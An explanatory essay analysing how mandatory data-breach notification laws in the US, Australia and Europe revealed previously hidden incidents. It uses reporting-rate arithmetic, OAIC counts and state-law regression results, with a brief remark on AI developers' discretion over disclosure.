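# What mandatory cyber breach notification revealed about hidden incidents, and what it implies for AI developers

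## How breaches come to be counted, and what the disclosure laws require

In a data breach, someone without authority obtains information that an organisation holds, typically personal data about customers, patients or employees. Until the early 2000s, American companies generally decided for themselves whether to disclose a breach, which is known as a voluntary regime. Breach-notification laws replaced this with a mandatory regime, in which companies must report incidents that meet a stated threshold. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other state had one by 2018. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, added a separate reporting duty for public companies.

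*Information availability and data breaches* (Bisogni, 2020) describes the purposes of the disclosure laws as giving organisations a reason to prevent breaches and giving the people affected a chance to limit the damage, especially from identity theft. Statistics were a by-product, as incidents that would have stayed private began to appear on public lists and gave outsiders some idea of what companies had been keeping to themselves. This also interests people outside cybersecurity, because the companies that develop advanced AI have long had wide discretion over which of their failures to disclose. But a published count includes only the incidents that remain after others have dropped out at several points, and readers need to distinguish those points before they can interpret the count.

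### From the incident to the public list

In April 2002 a hacker broke into computers run by California's payroll department. InformationWeek reported that the computers held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees, who did not find out for two months. According to the law firm Littler, the breach went unreported for several weeks after it was detected, and the database included state legislators. The legislature passed its notification law the same year.

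The payroll breach went through four steps: it happened, the organisation detected it, the victims were told, and the public learned of it. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) picture this sequence as an iceberg in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, with public breaches at the tip and undetected ones at the bottom. A hidden incident is one that happened but is missing from a given count, and it can go missing at any step after the first.

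Some breaches are never detected, and others take a long time to surface. Bisogni and colleagues read the notification letters that attorneys general in four states published for 2014. On average, the letters went out 102 days after the breach and 44 days after its discovery, which suggests that these companies took roughly two months to notice. Breaches that nobody noticed generated no letters, so the average excludes them. The study did find an indirect sign of undetected breaches. Retailers and other general businesses had the lowest rate of reported breaches per firm, and their letters mentioned accidental disclosures 43% less often than an even spread of causes across sectors would predict. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that many such firms lack the monitoring to catch their own mistakes. That is plausible, but the pattern would look the same if firms noticed accidents and did not report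 them.

A company that does detect a breach must then decide whether to disclose it. Staying silent saves the cost of letters, call centres, credit monitoring and lawyers, and avoids bad publicity for the time being, but it risks a penalty, and a worse scandal if the story comes out later. The law sometimes permits silence, through the exemptions described below, and a company may also simply delay disclosure. Google learned in March 2018 of a breach affecting half a million accounts and disclosed it that October (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1035*, 2019), so it was a hidden incident to anyone counting breaches that summer.

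Notification does not make a breach public either. If a company writes to 300 customers, nobody else may learn of the breach. When Bisogni and colleagues wrote, 22 states required notice to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, and only seven of them published what they received. Letters from four states that published them accounted for about 40% of the breaches on the leading national list in 2014, although those states had only 14% of US firms and 15% of the population. Bisogni and colleagues take this as a sign that many breaches are notified but never made public. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of publication, since a Texas company with customers in California also writes to California's attorney general, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

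The whole sequence fits into one line:

published count = N × d × n × p

Here N is the number of incidents, d is the share that organisations detect, n is the share of detected incidents about which they notify someone, and p is the share of notified incidents that become public. Each share applies only to the incidents left after the previous step, so the formula holds by definition, whether or not the steps are independent. The following invented example starts with 1,000 incidents.

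| Step | Share that passes | Incidents remaining | Incidents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach happens | – | 1,000 | – |
| The organisation detects it | d = 0.6 | 600 | 400 |
| Someone receives notice | n = 0.5 | 300 | 300 |
| The public learns of it | p = 0.4 | 120 | 180 |

The public list shows 120 breaches. If a new law raised n from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the list would grow to 192. The list would grow more, to 240, if companies behaved exactly as before but attorneys general put more of the letters online, raising p from 0.4 to 0.8.

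Breaches do not always follow this path. Bisogni and colleagues cite work by Ablon and others in which 44% of consumers had heard of a breach from another source, often the media or a bank, before they received the official notice. A journalist's report can therefore put a breach on the public list even if the company has notified nobody. The formula simplifies this, but it is useful for separating factors that a single total combines.

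### What the state laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) set the pattern for later breach notification laws. It applies to state agencies and to any person or business that does business in California, wherever it is headquartered, and owns or licenses computerised personal information. They must tell every California resident whose unencrypted information an unauthorised person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired. A contractor that only maintains the data must tell the data's owner about the breach.

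The statute defined personal information narrowly, as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account or card number with any code needed to use it. A stolen list of names and home addresses did not count, and neither did information lawfully available from government records. The duty to notify did not cover encrypted data, or access in good faith by an employee for the organisation's own purposes, provided that the data went no further. Notice had to go out "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but the statute set no deadline in days, and police could ask for notice to be delayed.

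The 2002 text did not require companies to tell the attorney general or any other regulator about a breach, so it created no official tally. According to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*, the duty to tell the attorney general dates only from 2012, and it applies when a single breach leads to notices to more than 500 Californians. The 2002 text also allows substitute notice if individual letters would cost over $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people. The organisation must then email those whose addresses it has, post a conspicuous notice on its website and inform major statewide media. The press could therefore learn of the largest breaches from the notice itself, while notices of small breaches went by post.

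Other states followed over the next fifteen years. Alabama and South Dakota came last, with laws that took effect on June 1 and July 1, 2018, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, now counts 54 laws, including those of the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. It says the laws amount to a nationwide mandate, but differences among them complicate compliance.

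One difference is how states define personal data. California has since added medical and health insurance information, unique biometric data, and usernames or email addresses with the passwords that open an account, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by a consumer advocacy group, lists 24 states that cover medical data, 22 that cover biometric identifiers and only nine that cover paper records. A box of patient files left on a train is therefore a notifiable breach in some states but not in others.

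The laws also differ in their exemptions. Many exempt encrypted data, but the more important exemption here is for risk of harm, which lets an organisation stay silent if it judges that a breach is unlikely to harm anyone. According to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Law Chart* (2025), Alabama's 45-day deadline starts only when the organisation has found both that a breach occurred and that it is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm. Bisogni and colleagues counted such a clause in 39 states, whereas the IAPP finds a harm standard in about 30 of the laws, probably because they interpret the statutes' varied wording on harm differently. Alaska is unusual in requiring a company to write to the attorney general only when it intends to rely on the exemption, which gives the government a record of the decision not to tell the victims.

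Bisogni and colleagues found that 43 states excused organisations that complied with certain other laws, such as HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, which has its own notification rule. Fourteen states let a company follow its own notification policy instead of the statutory procedure, as long as it disclosed its breaches.

State attorneys general enforce the disclosure laws and can seek penalties from companies that fail to notify. In many states they also receive breach reports. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 36 states that require a report to the attorney general or another state agency. According to the IAPP, Oregon and North Dakota require one once a breach affects 250 residents. The threshold is 500 in California, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania, and 1,000 in many other states. About 13 states, including New York, require a report regardless of how many people are affected.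 A breach that affects 200 people in each of two states may therefore be reported to one attorney general and not the other.

Of those 36 states, 21 make the reports available through searchable public portals. This is a large increase from the seven that Bisogni and colleagues found in 2017, though the two surveys may define publication differently. The p in the formula has therefore been rising for reasons unrelated to how forthcoming companies are.

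Timing also affects the counts. Since January 1, 2026, California has required notice to residents within 30 days of discovery, with allowances for police needs and for working out the scope of the breach, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025). Privacy Rights Clearinghouse calculates that only about 10% of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day deadline. It counts from the date of the breach rather than the date of discovery, so the figure makes companies look slower than they would under the law. The California committee found that many breaches on the attorney general's 2025 list dated back more than a year, so a count by year of notice can differ noticeably from a count by year of breach.

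### The federal rules

The SEC (2023) designed its rule for investors, so it requires public companies to disclose material cyber incidents, meaning those that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. Companies report them under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports, and must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company. The filing is due within four business days of the company deciding that the incident is material, rather than discovering it, but the company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The US Attorney General can postpone a filing on grounds of national security or public safety. A series of related intrusions can count as a single incident. The duty has applied to most companies since December 18, 2023. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting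 Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024) notes that many early filings under Item 1.05 said the company had not yet found the incident material. In response, SEC official Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they have judged material and to use another item, such as Item 8.01, for anything they disclose by choice. A company that later finds such an incident material must file again under Item 1.05. In April 2026, five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow the rule, as Free Writings (2026) reported.

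A duty to report incidents need not add anything to the public record. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to the SEC, these reports will stay confidential except in anonymised form. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that companies were still waiting for the act's implementing rules in late September 2026. Once the rules apply, the government may know much more about how many incidents occur, while the public list of named breaches stays the same.

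### Who compiles the lists

No American authority keeps a complete register of breaches. Researchers mostly rely on lists compiled by private groups, chiefly the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a non-profit, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They also use the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents. The ITRC draws on the notices that attorneys general publish and on media reports, which include breaches that no attorney general has announced.

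Compilers' totals can differ widely, even for the same country under the same laws. For 2014, according to Bisogni and colleagues, the ITRC listed 783 breaches and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse 330. Switching lists between years would therefore make breaches appear to more than double or more than halve. The way breaches are recorded also varies. Bisogni and colleagues collected 430 letters from four states for 2014 and could match 311 to ITRC entries; the rest were missing partly because the ITRC had grouped smaller breaches together and dated some to 2013. The California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches*, the state's public list of sample notices, carries a warning that the organisation sending a notice is sometimes not the one that was breached. Several banks, for example, may write to their customers about the same theft of card numbers from another organisation.

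The compilers do not pretend otherwise. "We are certain that our ITRC breach list underreports the problem," the ITRC wrote in 2017.

### What a rise in reports can and cannot measure

Estimating that shortfall requires three terms. The reporting rate is the share of incidents of a given kind that reach a given recipient, such as a regulator, the police or the public. The hidden share is one minus the reporting rate. The rise factor is the count after a reporting duty begins divided by the count before it.

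The words "of a stated kind" and "stated recipient" matter because the hidden share depends on which breaches are counted and who was told. In the invented example above, organisations notified someone about 300 of the 600 breaches they detected, so the hidden share is 50%. The public learned of 120 out of all 1,000 breaches, so the share hidden from the public is 88%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know what each is a share of to interpret it. Only the 50% concerns breaches that companies knew about and kept quiet.

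Now suppose that a law makes reporting compulsory. Write v for the share of detected incidents that companies reported when they had a choice, and c for the share they report under the new duty, which is their rate of compliance. If nothing else changes, then:

count before = N × d × v × p

count after = N × d × c × p

rise factor = c ÷ v

voluntary reporting rate = v = c ÷ rise factor

If reports quadruple and companies comply in 80% of cases, companies had voluntarily reported 20% (0.8 ÷ 4) of the incidents they knew of. With perfect compliance, the voluntary rate would be 25%, so under these assumptions a fourfold rise implies that companies had reported at most a quarter of known incidents. Compliance is hard to observe because illegally unreported incidents stay hidden, but this upper limit holds whatever the compliance rate.

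It holds, though, only if incidents, detection and scope all stay the same. Scope covers both the kinds of event that count and the share of reports that get published. In the earlier example, reports rose fourfold and compliance was 80%. If the number of incidents doubled over the same period, the law accounts for only a twofold rise, and the voluntary rate was 40%. If the share of reports published, p, also doubled, the voluntary rate was 80%, the same as the compliance rate. In that case the law uncovered no concealment, and the whole increase came from more attacks and more complete publication of reports.

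There are reasons to doubt each assumption. In justifying its rule, the SEC described a substantial rise in the prevalence of cyber incidents. Bisogni and colleagues cite a statistical study by Edwards and others that found no increase in the frequency of US breaches over a decade, but that study used a public dataset, which included only breaches that had passed all four steps. Notification laws may themselves reduce the number of breaches, N, since prevention was one of their purposes. They may also raise the detection rate, d, because a company with a legal duty to report has more reason to look. Scope has changed most visibly, as California's definition of personal data has expanded to include medical records and passwords. Companies may also report events that fall below the threshold, as some did in their early Item 1.05 filings, and these events add to the later count even though they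 were not concealed before.

A flat count is no easier to interpret. If companies report a tenth of the breaches they detect before a law takes effect, then ignore the law and keep reporting a tenth, the rise factor is 1 even though nine in ten detected breaches are still hidden.

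## Counts before and after reporting became compulsory

The most direct way to find out what a reporting duty uncovers is to count reports before and after it begins. This hardly works for the American state laws, because few people counted breaches until those laws made reporting compulsory. Australia is a better case because the same office, its privacy regulator, counted both the voluntary reports it had taken for years and the compulsory ones that began in 2018.

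### ChoicePoint and the first American counts

California's law had been in force for more than a year before it led to a national scandal. On September 27, 2004, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal data to businesses, noticed suspicious activity by a few small customers in the Los Angeles area. According to ChoicePoint's *Form 8-K* (2005), these customers had used stolen identities and altered documents to open accounts, which let them look up names, addresses, Social Security numbers and some credit reports. The company went to the police. According to the ACLU briefing *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case*, ChoicePoint then waited more than three months before writing to anyone affected, and at first it wrote only to Californians.

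About 35,000 of those people lived in California and another 110,000 lived in other states, none of which required notice. In mid-February 2005, after the California letters had become public, ChoicePoint announced that it would write to the other 110,000. ChoicePoint's explanation, according to the Associated Press story in SecurityInfoWatch's *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005), was that sheriff's investigators had told it the fraud ring appeared to be national. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) attributes the change to pressure from the attorneys general of 19 states. Both could be true, and ChoicePoint told its investors that attorneys general were requiring notice to residents of their states.

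Joanne McNabb, who ran California's Office of Privacy Protection, doubted that anyone would have heard of the breach without the state's law: "They wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody." ChoicePoint's history supports this. In 2002, before the law took effect, two fraudsters had obtained at least 7,000 of the company's records in a similar way, and the ACLU found that ChoicePoint had apparently told neither the consumers nor the public. The company did disclose the later breach, but this is only one pair of cases, and the later breach was about twenty times larger, so it might have become public anyway.

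The law also affected the reported size of the breach. ChoicePoint searched its records back only to July 1, 2003, the day California's law took effect. The widely quoted figure of 145,000 victims therefore leaves out anyone whose data the fraudsters obtained earlier. The total had passed 163,000 by the time ChoicePoint settled with 43 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *AG McKenna announces multistate settlement ChoicePoint stemming data breach*.

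Within days, Bank of America also disclosed that it had lost tapes with the account details of 1.2 million federal employees, and a few weeks later LexisNexis said that hackers had obtained 32,000 records. By April 2005, 26 states were considering notification bills. In *ChoicePoint Data Breach*, a post on the TeachPrivacy blog, the legal scholar Daniel Solove says that extensive attention to data breaches began with ChoicePoint.

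There is no usable count of breaches in 2002 to compare with the count for 2005. The best-known public list, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse chronology, starts in 2005 and held 4,571 American breaches by mid-September 2015, an average of about 430 a year. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) quotes Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who say that there were surely many breaches before 2005 but "there isn't much recorded history", since companies did not have to report them. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) models breaches from 2000 onwards, but until mid-2003 no state law required companies to disclose breaches where someone compiling a list could find them. Any increase calculated across 2003 or 2005 would therefore reflect both new openness from companies and new interest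 from compilers, and the data provide no way to separate the two.

### A flat decade

There is no baseline from before the laws, but there is a long series of counts from after the first law. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list to test whether breaches had become larger or more frequent between 2005 and 2015. As mentioned earlier, it found no increase in frequency, and its method matters for interpreting breach counts.

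The study used only the 2,253 breaches for which the list gave a number of exposed records, and split them into negligent ones, such as lost laptops, and malicious ones, such as hacks. It modelled the daily number of breaches made public with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more bunching than purely random arrivals would produce. The average daily rate could follow a polynomial curve over time, and the study selected the curve's shape using a statistical criterion that penalises needless complexity. The selected curve was flat for both kinds of breach, at an estimated 0.364 negligent and 0.200 malicious breaches a day, or about 206 a year in total.

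This is surprising, because over the same decade notification laws spread from a handful of states to nearly all of them. If each new law had exposed many hidden incidents, the national count should have risen. Perhaps it did not because companies with customers nationwide already had to notify Californians, and after ChoicePoint it was hard to notify only them. If so, the laws had their main effect at the very start of the list, too early for the list to measure. Reporting may also have improved while the number of incidents fell, or the count may have stayed steady because a small non-profit could find and enter only so many breaches. The analysis also leaves out half the list, so it would not have shown a rise in breaches with no stated size.

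Edwards and colleagues also warned against reading much into a single year's change. The security company Symantec had reported that the number of breaches rose 62% in 2013. When they simulated their model, a rise of that size from one year to the next happened 14% of the time with no underlying trend. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with their own estimates. If days are independent, the fitted rates imply annual totals of about 206 with a standard deviation of about 16, so a 62% jump should almost never occur. The warning applies more strongly to the number of records exposed, because one enormous breach can dominate a year's total.

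Other studies mostly dispute the finding on size. Wheatley and colleagues found that the largest breaches were growing, and expected the maximum to rise by half over five years. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found a clear upward trend in the size of hacking breaches, while the size of other kinds was roughly stable. Both results are compatible with a flat count of incidents, but they show why the number of records exposed is a poor measure of what a reporting law achieves. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that the chance of a breach exceeding a given size falls so slowly with size that the total number of lost records grows faster than time, roughly as time to the power 1.4. Doubling the period of observation would multiply the total by about 2.7, even if the rates of breaches and reporting stayed the same. Incident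 counts avoid this problem, but in them a misaddressed letter counts as much as the loss of 80 million medical insurance records.

### Australia's switch from voluntary to compulsory reports

Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme began on February 22, 2018. It requires businesses and federal agencies covered by the Privacy Act to tell the people affected and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, about any breach likely to cause someone serious harm. Before then, reporting to the OAIC was voluntary, and organisations did not have to tell the people affected. The OAIC generally cannot name the organisations that report to it. Its figures therefore count the reports it receives, and are not affected by the changes in how much gets published that make the American lists hard to interpret.

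The table combines the OAIC's own counts with three that follow from percentage changes reported elsewhere, marked "about".

| Period | Reports | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 – June 2014 | about 67 | Voluntary |
| July 2014 – June 2015 | 110 | Voluntary |
| July 2015 – June 2016 | 107 | Voluntary |
| July 2016 – June 2017 | 114 | Voluntary |
| April 2017 – March 2018 | 159 | Voluntary reports only |
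| April 2018 – March 2019 | 964 | Mandatory reports only |
| July 2020 – June 2021 | about 980 | Mandatory |
| 2023 | about 890 | Mandatory |
| 2024 | 1,112 | Mandatory |
| 2025 | 1,205 | Mandatory |

Reports to the OAIC rose quickly after notification became compulsory. It received eight mandatory reports in the last week of February 2018 and 55 in March, according to its *Notifiable Data Breaches Quarterly Statistics Report* (2018). It received another 242 in the following quarter. The OAIC's annual report gives a total of 305 by the end of June, a little over four months after the scheme began. Voluntary reporting had produced 331 in the three years to June 2017.

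OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month Insights Report* (2019) gives the increase in the first full year as 712%, close to where it lists 964 mandatory reports. The percentage is based on all 1,132 reports the regulator received in the year to March 2019, including 168 that organisations sent voluntarily, usually because the breach fell below the threshold or the Privacy Act did not cover them. The regulator had received 159 voluntary reports the year before. Dividing 1,132 by 159 gives 7.12, so reports rose to 712% of their former level, an increase of 612%.

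The rise factor is therefore 7.12. Anyone who takes the published percentage at its word will add one to it and get 8.12, which makes voluntary reporting look slightly rarer than it was. Using the relation from the previous section, in which the voluntary reporting rate is compliance divided by the rise factor:

full compliance: 1 ÷ 7.12 ≈ 14%

half compliance: 0.5 ÷ 7.12 ≈ 7%

The mistaken factor of 8.12 would change the figures only slightly, to 12% and 6%. The choice of baseline matters at least as much, as the next table shows.

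| Count after | Count before | Rise factor | Voluntary rate, full compliance | Voluntary rate, half compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,132 (all reports) | 159 (year to March 2018) | 7.1 | 14% | 7% |
| 964 (mandatory only) | 159 (year to March 2018) | 6.1 | 16% | 8% |
| 964 (mandatory only) | 114 (year to June 2017) | 8.5 | 12% | 6% |
| 1,132 (all reports) | 114 (year to June 2017) | 9.9 | 10% | 5% |

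Each row can be justified. The year to March 2018 is the closest in time, but it may include organisations that had begun to practise for the new duty, which would explain why voluntary reports rose by 39% from the year to June 2017. The earlier year avoids that problem but is less recent. Comparing all reports in both periods treats them alike. Counting only the 964 removes minor breaches from the later figure but not the earlier one, so it probably understates the rise. The baseline also depends on what counts as a report. The OAIC gave a total of 147 for calendar 2016 in reply to a request from a member of the public (Right to Know, *Number of identity theft incidents in Australia 2016*), but that total appears to include reports under a separate compulsory scheme for electronic health records.

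On these assumptions, organisations had been telling the regulator about between one in twenty and one in six of the serious breaches they knew of. Most of the rest stayed hidden, though not necessarily because organisations were deliberately concealing them. The OAIC attributes part of the rise to its own outreach and to heavy media coverage, and some organisations had presumably never heard of the voluntary scheme or saw no reason to use it. A better publicised voluntary scheme might have brought in more reports. Voluntary reports had already risen by 64% in the year to June 2015, three years before any general duty to report existed (Bushell-Embling, 2015, *OAIC informed of 110 data breaches in 2014–15*).

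### Seven years without a second jump

After the first year, the Australian count barely grew for some time. *Latest OAIC data breach report* (Dissent, 2021), a post relaying an analysis by KPMG Law, gives 446 reports for the first half of 2021, 16% fewer than in the previous half-year. The OAIC counted 1,112 reports in 2024, and Capital Brief's *Data breaches hit all-time high* (2025) put that total 25% above 2023's. This implies about 890 reports in 2023, fewer than in the scheme's first full year. The count reached a record 1,205 in 2025. Half-yearly counts vary a good deal. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report* (2025) lists 595 reports for the second half of 2024, and Computer Weekly's *Fewer data breaches in Australia, but human error now a bigger threat* gives 532 for the first half of 2025.

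The count rose sevenfold within a few months of the switch to compulsory reporting. From the first full year to 2025 it rose by 25%, or a little over 3% a year. The initial jump evidently did not come from a process that continued afterwards, which points to the new duty to report as the cause.

The counts do not show whether Australian organisations now report nearly all breaches. If compliance had risen gradually from half to full while the number of breaches stayed the same, the count would have doubled, which it did not. But the count would be equally steady if compliance had settled at 90% in 2018 or at 40%. Compliance could also have risen while the number of breaches fell. Annan Boag, an OAIC official, attributed the 2024 record partly to continuing security problems and partly to organisations getting better at detecting and reporting breaches, so the regulator does not treat the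 recent rise as a simple measure of attacks.

### What European counts add about compliance

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made breach reporting compulsory in May 2018. Organisations must report a breach to their national data protection authority within 72 hours, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) notes that in the first eight months authorities received roughly 15,400 reports in the Netherlands, 12,600 in Germany and 10,600 in the United Kingdom, and it describes growth after mandatory reporting as an international trend. Without earlier counts for comparison, these totals don't show how much reporting grew.

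The Netherlands allows a different kind of comparison, because it had already made reporting compulsory in January 2016 for breaches with a considerable likelihood of serious adverse effects. The GDPR replaced that scheme with one that had a lower threshold and allowed much larger fines. According to the IAPP, the Dutch authority received 20,881 reports in 2018, of which 15,000 came after the GDPR took effect. That is about 41 a day before the change and 68 a day after it, a rise of two-thirds. This increase doesn't show the effect of moving from voluntary to compulsory reporting, but it gives a rough idea of how much a change in threshold and penalties can affect the count when reporting is already compulsory. It is far smaller than the Australian jump.

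Dutch organisations were probably still failing to report many breaches. People affected by breaches complained to the authority about incidents that the responsible organisation had never reported, and the authority made such cases an enforcement priority. A weaker piece of evidence is the government's forecast when it proposed the law in 2014. It expected about 66,000 reports a year, more than three times the 2018 total, but members of parliament later heard that this was somewhat too high.

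Differences among countries under the same regulation raise a larger doubt about compliance. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues calculated reports per 100,000 firms over the same early period from figures that national authorities gave the European Data Protection Board. The Netherlands had 15,417, Ireland 8,282, Denmark 7,637, Germany 3,026, the United Kingdom 906, France 285 and Spain 108. If Spanish firms suffered reportable breaches at the same rate as Dutch firms, they were less than 1% as likely to report one. On the same assumption about German firms, they were less than 4% as likely.

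Those percentages can't be read as Spanish reporting rates. The authors mention that a high count may reflect better detection or a cautious business culture that prefers to over-report, and the IAPP's correspondent adds that multinational companies with headquarters in the Netherlands may report foreign breaches there. But these factors seem too small to explain all of a 143-fold difference between countries with the same legal duty, so some of it must come from firms that do not detect or do not report breaches. Compliance in Australia may also have been lower than the half assumed for illustration in the Australian calculation. If organisations there reported one in five of the breaches they had to report, the voluntary rate would have been about 3%.

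### Testing the other explanations of Australia's jump

Accounting for non-compliance lowers the estimate of voluntary reporting, but accounting for several other factors could raise it, because they would have increased the count even if organisations had become no more willing to report.

An increase in attacks is unlikely to explain most of the jump, since voluntary reports had been flat for three years and the rise came within weeks of the law. More hacking also wouldn't explain the rise in reports of staff mistakes, such as sending letters to the wrong address. In the year to June 2017, human error accounted for 46% of the 114 voluntary reports, or about 52. In the first full year of the scheme, it accounted for 340 of the 964, between six and seven times as many. Reports of everything else rose about tenfold, which could mean that attacks did increase somewhat, or that organisations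 had been more reluctant to admit to them. Even if the 39% rise in voluntary reports just before the scheme reflected real growth in incidents, and the same growth happened again the next year, the voluntary reporting rate would be 20% instead of 14%, assuming full compliance with the scheme.

Wider scope explains even less in Australia's case, because the law's scope was narrower than that of the voluntary scheme before it. The duty applied to organisations that already had security obligations under the Privacy Act, and only to breaches likely to cause serious harm, whereas the voluntary scheme had accepted reports of any kind from anyone. The American states, by contrast, have kept adding new kinds of personal data to their laws.

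A single breach can also generate many reports. After an intruder got into the systems of PageUp, an online recruitment company, in 2018, the OAIC received more than 50 notifications from PageUp and its clients between April and June. The OAIC counts notifications about the same breach as one. Counting each separately would have inflated that quarter's total by about a fifth. The OAIC identified only 11 breaches of this type in the year, so double counting cannot account for much of the 964.

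Cautious over-reporting is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the rise. An organisation that faces a penalty for silence and none for an unnecessary report has reason to report when in doubt. The OAIC warned that reports below the threshold could make people tired of notifications, and the IAPP's correspondent suspected that the Dutch total included security weaknesses that had never led to a breach. The Dutch breaches were mostly small, with 58% affecting one person. In Australia, 232 of the 964 affected one person and another 177 affected between two and ten. Even if all 409 of these reports were needless, and none of the previous year's 159 voluntary reports were, the remaining 555 would be 3.5 times the voluntary total, which implies a voluntary reporting rate of at most 29%. That assumption is too harsh, because one misdirected medical file can seriously harm a patient. The fall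 in human error's share of reports, from 46% to 35%, also suggests that organisations were not mainly reporting trivial mistakes.

The remaining explanation, better detection, is the hardest to test with the Australian figures. The scheme requires organisations to assess any suspected breach and to take reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. An organisation that might once have ignored an odd login now has to find out what happened, so the law probably raised the number of breaches that organisations knew about as well as the share they reported. This effect could have begun on the first day, so the speed of the jump does not rule it out. For detection to explain the whole jump, however, organisations would have had to start detecting seven times as many breaches almost at once. A doubling is easier to imagine, and it would put the voluntary reporting rate at 28% with full compliance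 and 14% with half compliance.

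## Comparing US states with stricter and looser laws

The United States has no baseline like Australia's, but its states have had stricter and looser laws at the same time, so they can be compared with each other. If a state with a loose law has fewer breaches on the public list than a similar state with a strict one, the gap is an estimate of how many breaches are missing from the list because of the loose law. Bisogni and colleagues made this comparison for 2014 and 2015.

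### How the comparison works

The researchers took 1,502 breaches from the ITRC's list and sorted them by year, sector and the state where the breached organisation had its headquarters. The five sectors were finance, medicine, education, government, and a large remainder called retail and other business. This produced 478 combinations of year, sector and state, and they counted the breaches in each. A state with twice as many hospitals should have about twice as many hospital breaches, so they also needed the number of organisations in each combination, which they took from the 2012 census. The census leaves out government offices, so they used the number of medical centres as a stand-in for those.

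They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. It searches for the set of multipliers that best reproduces the observed counts:

expected breaches = organisations × base rate × sector multiplier × multiplier for each provision in the state's law

The number of organisations is the model's "offset", which means that predicted breaches are set in proportion to it and its effect is not estimated. For retail and other business in a state with none of the provisions under study, the base rate is about 4.7 reported breaches a year per 100,000 firms. If that state's attorney general received and published breach notices, the predicted rate would be 1.43 times as high, or about 6.7.

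The comparison depends on one large assumption, that organisations in the same sector suffer breaches at the same rate in every state. In the terms used earlier, incidents per firm (N) and the detection rate (d) must be equal across states, so that they cancel when one state's count per firm is divided by another's:

count in state A ÷ count in state B = (n × p in state A) ÷ (n × p in state B)

What remains is notification (n) and publication (p), the parts a notification law can most directly change.

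### Which provisions went with more reports

The table gives the multiplier for each provision. A value of 1 means no difference, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

| Provision | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives notices and publishes them | 1.43 | 1.07–1.93 |
| Attorney general receives notices but does not publish them | 1.05 | 0.86–1.28 |
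| Credit agencies must receive notice | 1.34 | 1.11–1.61 |
| Risk-of-harm exemption | 0.79 | 0.65–0.97 |
| Cap on penalties | 0.95 | 0.80–1.12 |
| Customers may sue over a failure to notify | 1.13 | 0.94–1.35 |

Publication by the attorney general was associated with 43% more reported breaches, while notifying the attorney general without publication made no detectable difference. Part of the 43% is almost automatic, because the ITRC collects breaches from the websites of attorneys general who publish them. The figure therefore measures how much easier breaches are to find, and does not show that companies in those states are more forthcoming. It also rests on only four states that published letters throughout the two years (California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont) and two that began in mid-2015 (Washington and Montana). Maine and Indiana posted lists of breaches without the letters,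 and the ITRC used those lists too, but Bisogni and colleagues do not list either state among the publishers. If they coded both as non-publishing, the model understates the effect of publication.

The size of the breaches supports the idea that publication brings hidden ones to light. Median breach sizes were smallest in states where the attorney general published notices. In states where the attorney general did not publish and credit agencies received no notice, the median reported breach affected 2,929 records if the attorney general received no notices, and 6,000 if the attorney general received them and kept them private. This makes sense if breaches in non-publishing states become public mainly when a victim tells a journalist. If one victim in 5,000 does so, a breach affecting 100 people has a 2% chance of becoming public, and one affecting 6,000 people has a 70% chance. The breaches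 missing from the list in non-publishing states are therefore probably mostly small, although the ITRC knew the size of only 55% of its breaches. Hidden incidents in general may not be milder, since companies may have more reason to hide the worst ones.

The 34% effect of notice to credit agencies is harder to explain because these agencies do not publish the notices. Bisogni and colleagues suggest that the agencies might pass the news to others or alert consumers a second time, or that companies might fear being caught misleading other businesses. But the duty to notify credit agencies applies only to breaches above a threshold of 1,000 to 10,000 people, depending on the state. It should therefore add more large breaches to the list and raise the median size, yet the median was smaller in states with this duty. At least some of the effect more likely comes from other differences between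 states that the model leaves out.

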